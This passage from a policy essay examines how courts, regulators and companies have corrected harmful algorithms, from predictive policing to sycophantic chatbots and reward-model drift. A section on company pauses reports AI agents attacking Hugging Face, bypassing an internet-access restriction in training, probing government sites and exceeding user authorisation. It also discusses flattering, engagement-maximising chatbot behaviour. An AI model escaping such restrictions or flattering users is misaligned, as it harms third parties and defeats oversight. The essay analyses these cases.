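The settlement agreement states that deputies' visits went beyond what the law allows any visitor and interfered with family relationships, but it also records that the sheriff denies liability. This makes it more ambiguous than Wilson, writing for the plaintiffs' lawyers, suggests in calling it an admission that the program violated the Constitution. The court had already found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face. It had left for trial whether deputies had applied them unconstitutionally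 to these four people, and the case settled before anyone ruled on that question.

The lawsuit's effect on the program is also a little uncertain. According to Reason, the sheriff's office told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list. The case had been running for about two years by then, so it may well have influenced the decision. The settlement clearly added an enforceable promise not to restart the program.

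Pasco's list identified individual people and was not a retrained forecast of places. The Institute for Justice (2021) drew this contrast when it announced the case, noting that most departments used data to identify areas. A resident of an over-patrolled area would have a much weaker claim, because deputies are unlikely to tell her that a patrol car is outside because of a forecast, and a car on a public street is not usually an injury she could sue over.

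### City bans

No US court appears to have ordered a police department to change the data or formula behind a place-based crime forecast, or how it is retrained. Where departments stopped using these forecasts, police chiefs or elected officials made the decision. In Los Angeles, the police chief ended the use of PredPol in a memo.

Police in Santa Cruz, California, were among the first to use PredPol, in 2011. A new police chief suspended the program in 2017, and in June 2020 the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing, the first such ban in the United States. The council could act on a general judgement that the risk was too high, without having to identify an injured resident or trace a patrol to the software.

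A ban of this kind stops a feedback loop without repairing it. Ensign and colleagues' filter might have removed some of the distortion in PredPol's forecasts, but no court or council required a department to try it. A department can easily stop using software that is only a minor aid, because officers can go back to their old methods. An AI company whose main product depends on preference training would resist a ban much more strongly.

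### A shift in a reward model

An AI company notifies nobody when it retrains a reward model. The change may make a chatbot only slightly more likely to agree with people, for example when they propose stopping a prescribed medicine.

Suppose that before an update 2 in every 100,000 conversations of this type lead to serious harm, and afterwards 3 do. Over ten million such conversations, the number of injured people rises from 200 to 300. The update has caused 100 injuries, but none of the 300 people can tell whether they would have been among the original 200. For each of them, the chance that the update caused the injury is

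(new rate − old rate) / new rate = (3 − 2) / 3 ≈ 33 per cent

Someone who sues for damages normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. With only these statistics, all 300 people would lose a claim about the update, even though it seriously harmed 100 people. They could succeed only if the update had more than doubled the rate of harm.

An injured user can instead claim that the chatbot should never have encouraged the plan. The evidence is often excellent because a chat log preserves every word, whereas many police stops leave hardly any record. So a harmful conversation can have an identifiable victim and a traceable cause. But the claim concerns the chatbot's answer, so a court could decide it without learning that a reward model had changed.

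### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave their son harmful instructions, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents about known dangers. OpenAI replied in November that Adam had misused the chatbot and broken its terms of service, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

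Thubron attributes several changes at OpenAI to the lawsuit, including a rule that ChatGPT may no longer discuss suicide with under-18s. The company relaxed some related mental health restrictions a month later. A rule like this might require further training or just a filter outside the model, and users can't tell which.

Thubron counted seven new suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a later suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design. Florida is also suing OpenAI and Altman. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One is from the parents of Mathias Habib, who was 15, and two are from adults who allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic.

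These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the central claim in the Raine case. No ruling in any of the suits appears to order the company to change how it trains a model. The remedies plaintiffs seek mostly concern the product. Habib's parents want damages and restrictions on children's access until someone independently verifies ChatGPT's safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

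IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the Habib complaint accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to maximise engagement. If a jury agreed that the objective itself was the defect, OpenAI could hardly fix it with a warning label. To prove the claim, the plaintiffs would need internal documents about what the company rewarded. Courts can order a defendant to hand over such evidence, and in Pasco County this process produced emails in which a deputy described the goal as making people "move away or go to prison". A lawsuit could reveal more about a reward model than any disclosure law now requires, even if it never leads to an order about training.

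### Official inquiries

In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote jointly to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for tests before release, independent audits, and direct notice to users whom such outputs might have harmed. These requests address the problem with GPT-4o much more directly than a rule about catastrophic risk does. The attorneys general warned that existing state laws might apply, but they would have to sue under one of those laws to compel the companies to act.

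A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency is still gathering information, so the inquiry has not changed training or products.

In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete both the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with them. Deleting the models mattered because a model keeps what it has learned after the company erases the data. But the case depended on deception about personal data, and a company that honestly collects thumbs-up ratings and trains a flattering chatbot on them has not obviously done anything similar.

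The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and ask for access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, and it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

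These powers apply to the model, so the Commission could require retraining. It doesn't need an injured person to come forward, but it does need a breach of the act or a risk large enough to count as systemic. The code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, which might cover an extremely sycophantic chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. A small drift towards agreeableness would be much harder to classify as harmful manipulation. The powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them.

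### Changes that companies made themselves

So far, the clearest interruptions of AI training have come from the companies doing the training. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

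A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause other training in which its most capable models used tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

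Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had released its GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts, so it now seems to give internal warnings more weight.

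No court or regulator has stopped an AI company's training in this way. The first pause came within weeks of the discovery, whereas the Pasco plaintiffs waited almost four years for a settlement. But nothing in these accounts suggests that a gradual error in a reward model prompted either pause. The incidents involved agents reaching systems they had no permission to use. That leaves logs, and in Hugging Face's case it also injured a company that had every reason to complain.

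On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. The FTC might still bring a deception case against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but secretly didn't, though presumably not against one that openly withdrew.

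### Whether self-interest is enough

People who trust companies to correct themselves can point out that OpenAI delayed its largest training run and postponed a flagship product, which must have been expensive. Developers also have the logs, the old checkpoints and the staff who understand them. An outside authority would need months to learn what developers already know.

Legal duties can even make a faulty measure harder to fix. Banks' obligations under ECOA helped defeat Fair Isaac's first attempt to stop piggybacking on strangers' credit accounts, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's requirements kept the old mortgage score in use long after its faults were known. A law that specified what reward models must measure could make a bad proxy just as hard to replace.

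Liability gives companies another reason to act and lets them choose the method. Suppose a fix would cost $10 million and prevent $40 million of harm. A company that expects to pay for all the harm will make the fix because it saves $30 million.

A sceptic would answer that companies rarely pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose an error causes $40 million in losses and would cost $10 million to fix. If only one victim in ten can prove what happened, the company can expect to pay $4 million in damages, so it saves $6 million by leaving the error in place. A court could make up the difference by awarding the successful victims ten times their losses, but it would have to estimate how many others never sued. That is difficult because many people misled by a chatbot don't know it.

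A company has even less incentive to fix an error that makes its product more popular. Customers complain when a coding model breaks their software, so Cursor wants to fix the model. OpenAI reversed its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but a rival that introduced the same flattery gradually might gain users and hear few complaints.

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a company will stop training when its systems visibly harm another organisation, but weak evidence that it will stop over errors that customers enjoy or that fall mainly on people who aren't customers. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and it had a great deal of money at stake in that decision.

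### What law would have to supply

Adverse action notices would not work well for individual chatbot answers. A chatbot produces billions of replies, and a statement of reasons with each one would tell users almost nothing about the reward model. The attorneys general's idea of notifying affected users is more practical. OpenAI knows which accounts used the faulty version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and could have told those users that the advice they received that week was unreliable. This would work for a fault with clear start and end dates, but if a fault developed gradually over many months, the company could not easily tell whom to notify.

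For AI models, the right to dispute an error could become a right to have a complaint about a harmful answer investigated. Correcting one reply would achieve little, but a company that had to record and count complaints would gain labels from people with a reason to object. Users who were happy with bad advice would still not complain.

The effects test may be the most useful thing to borrow, although the federal government has just dropped it for credit. A regulator could give an old and a new version of a model the same prompts and compare how often each produced a defined kind of harmful answer. If the rate had risen materially, the developer would have to justify the change. The regulator could still object if a different training set-up would make the model about as useful with less harm. The regulator wouldn't need to say which of the 300 injured users the update had hurt, because it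 would measure the increase directly.

Developers can rerun training to look for an alternative model, which is easier than testing a new lending formula and waiting for defaults. But Upstart and its monitor never agreed on whether an alternative lending model was accurate enough. Agreeing on how much usefulness a general chatbot should give up would be at least as hard, so the law would have to specify who decides.

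The order could combine Earnest's duty to govern its models and report on them with the continuing court supervision in Pasco County. A regulator might require a developer to retire a faulty reward model, restore an earlier policy and retrain from there. The regulator could then repeat the comparison between versions to check whether the harm had fallen.

Existing law helps least in defining the duty. Anti-discrimination law specifies the groups it protects and the decisions it covers. No comparable US statute prohibits training a chatbot to be too agreeable, and it would be hard to write one without defining "too agreeable". Legislators might do better to start with narrower harms that experts can recognise, such as encouraging someone to stop necessary medical treatment.

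Any of these procedures would also need old checkpoints, reward models and preference data, which companies don't have to keep. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours produces about 1,750 a year. The law could require it to keep one checkpoint a week, and every reward model it used, for as long as an injured person has to bring a claim.
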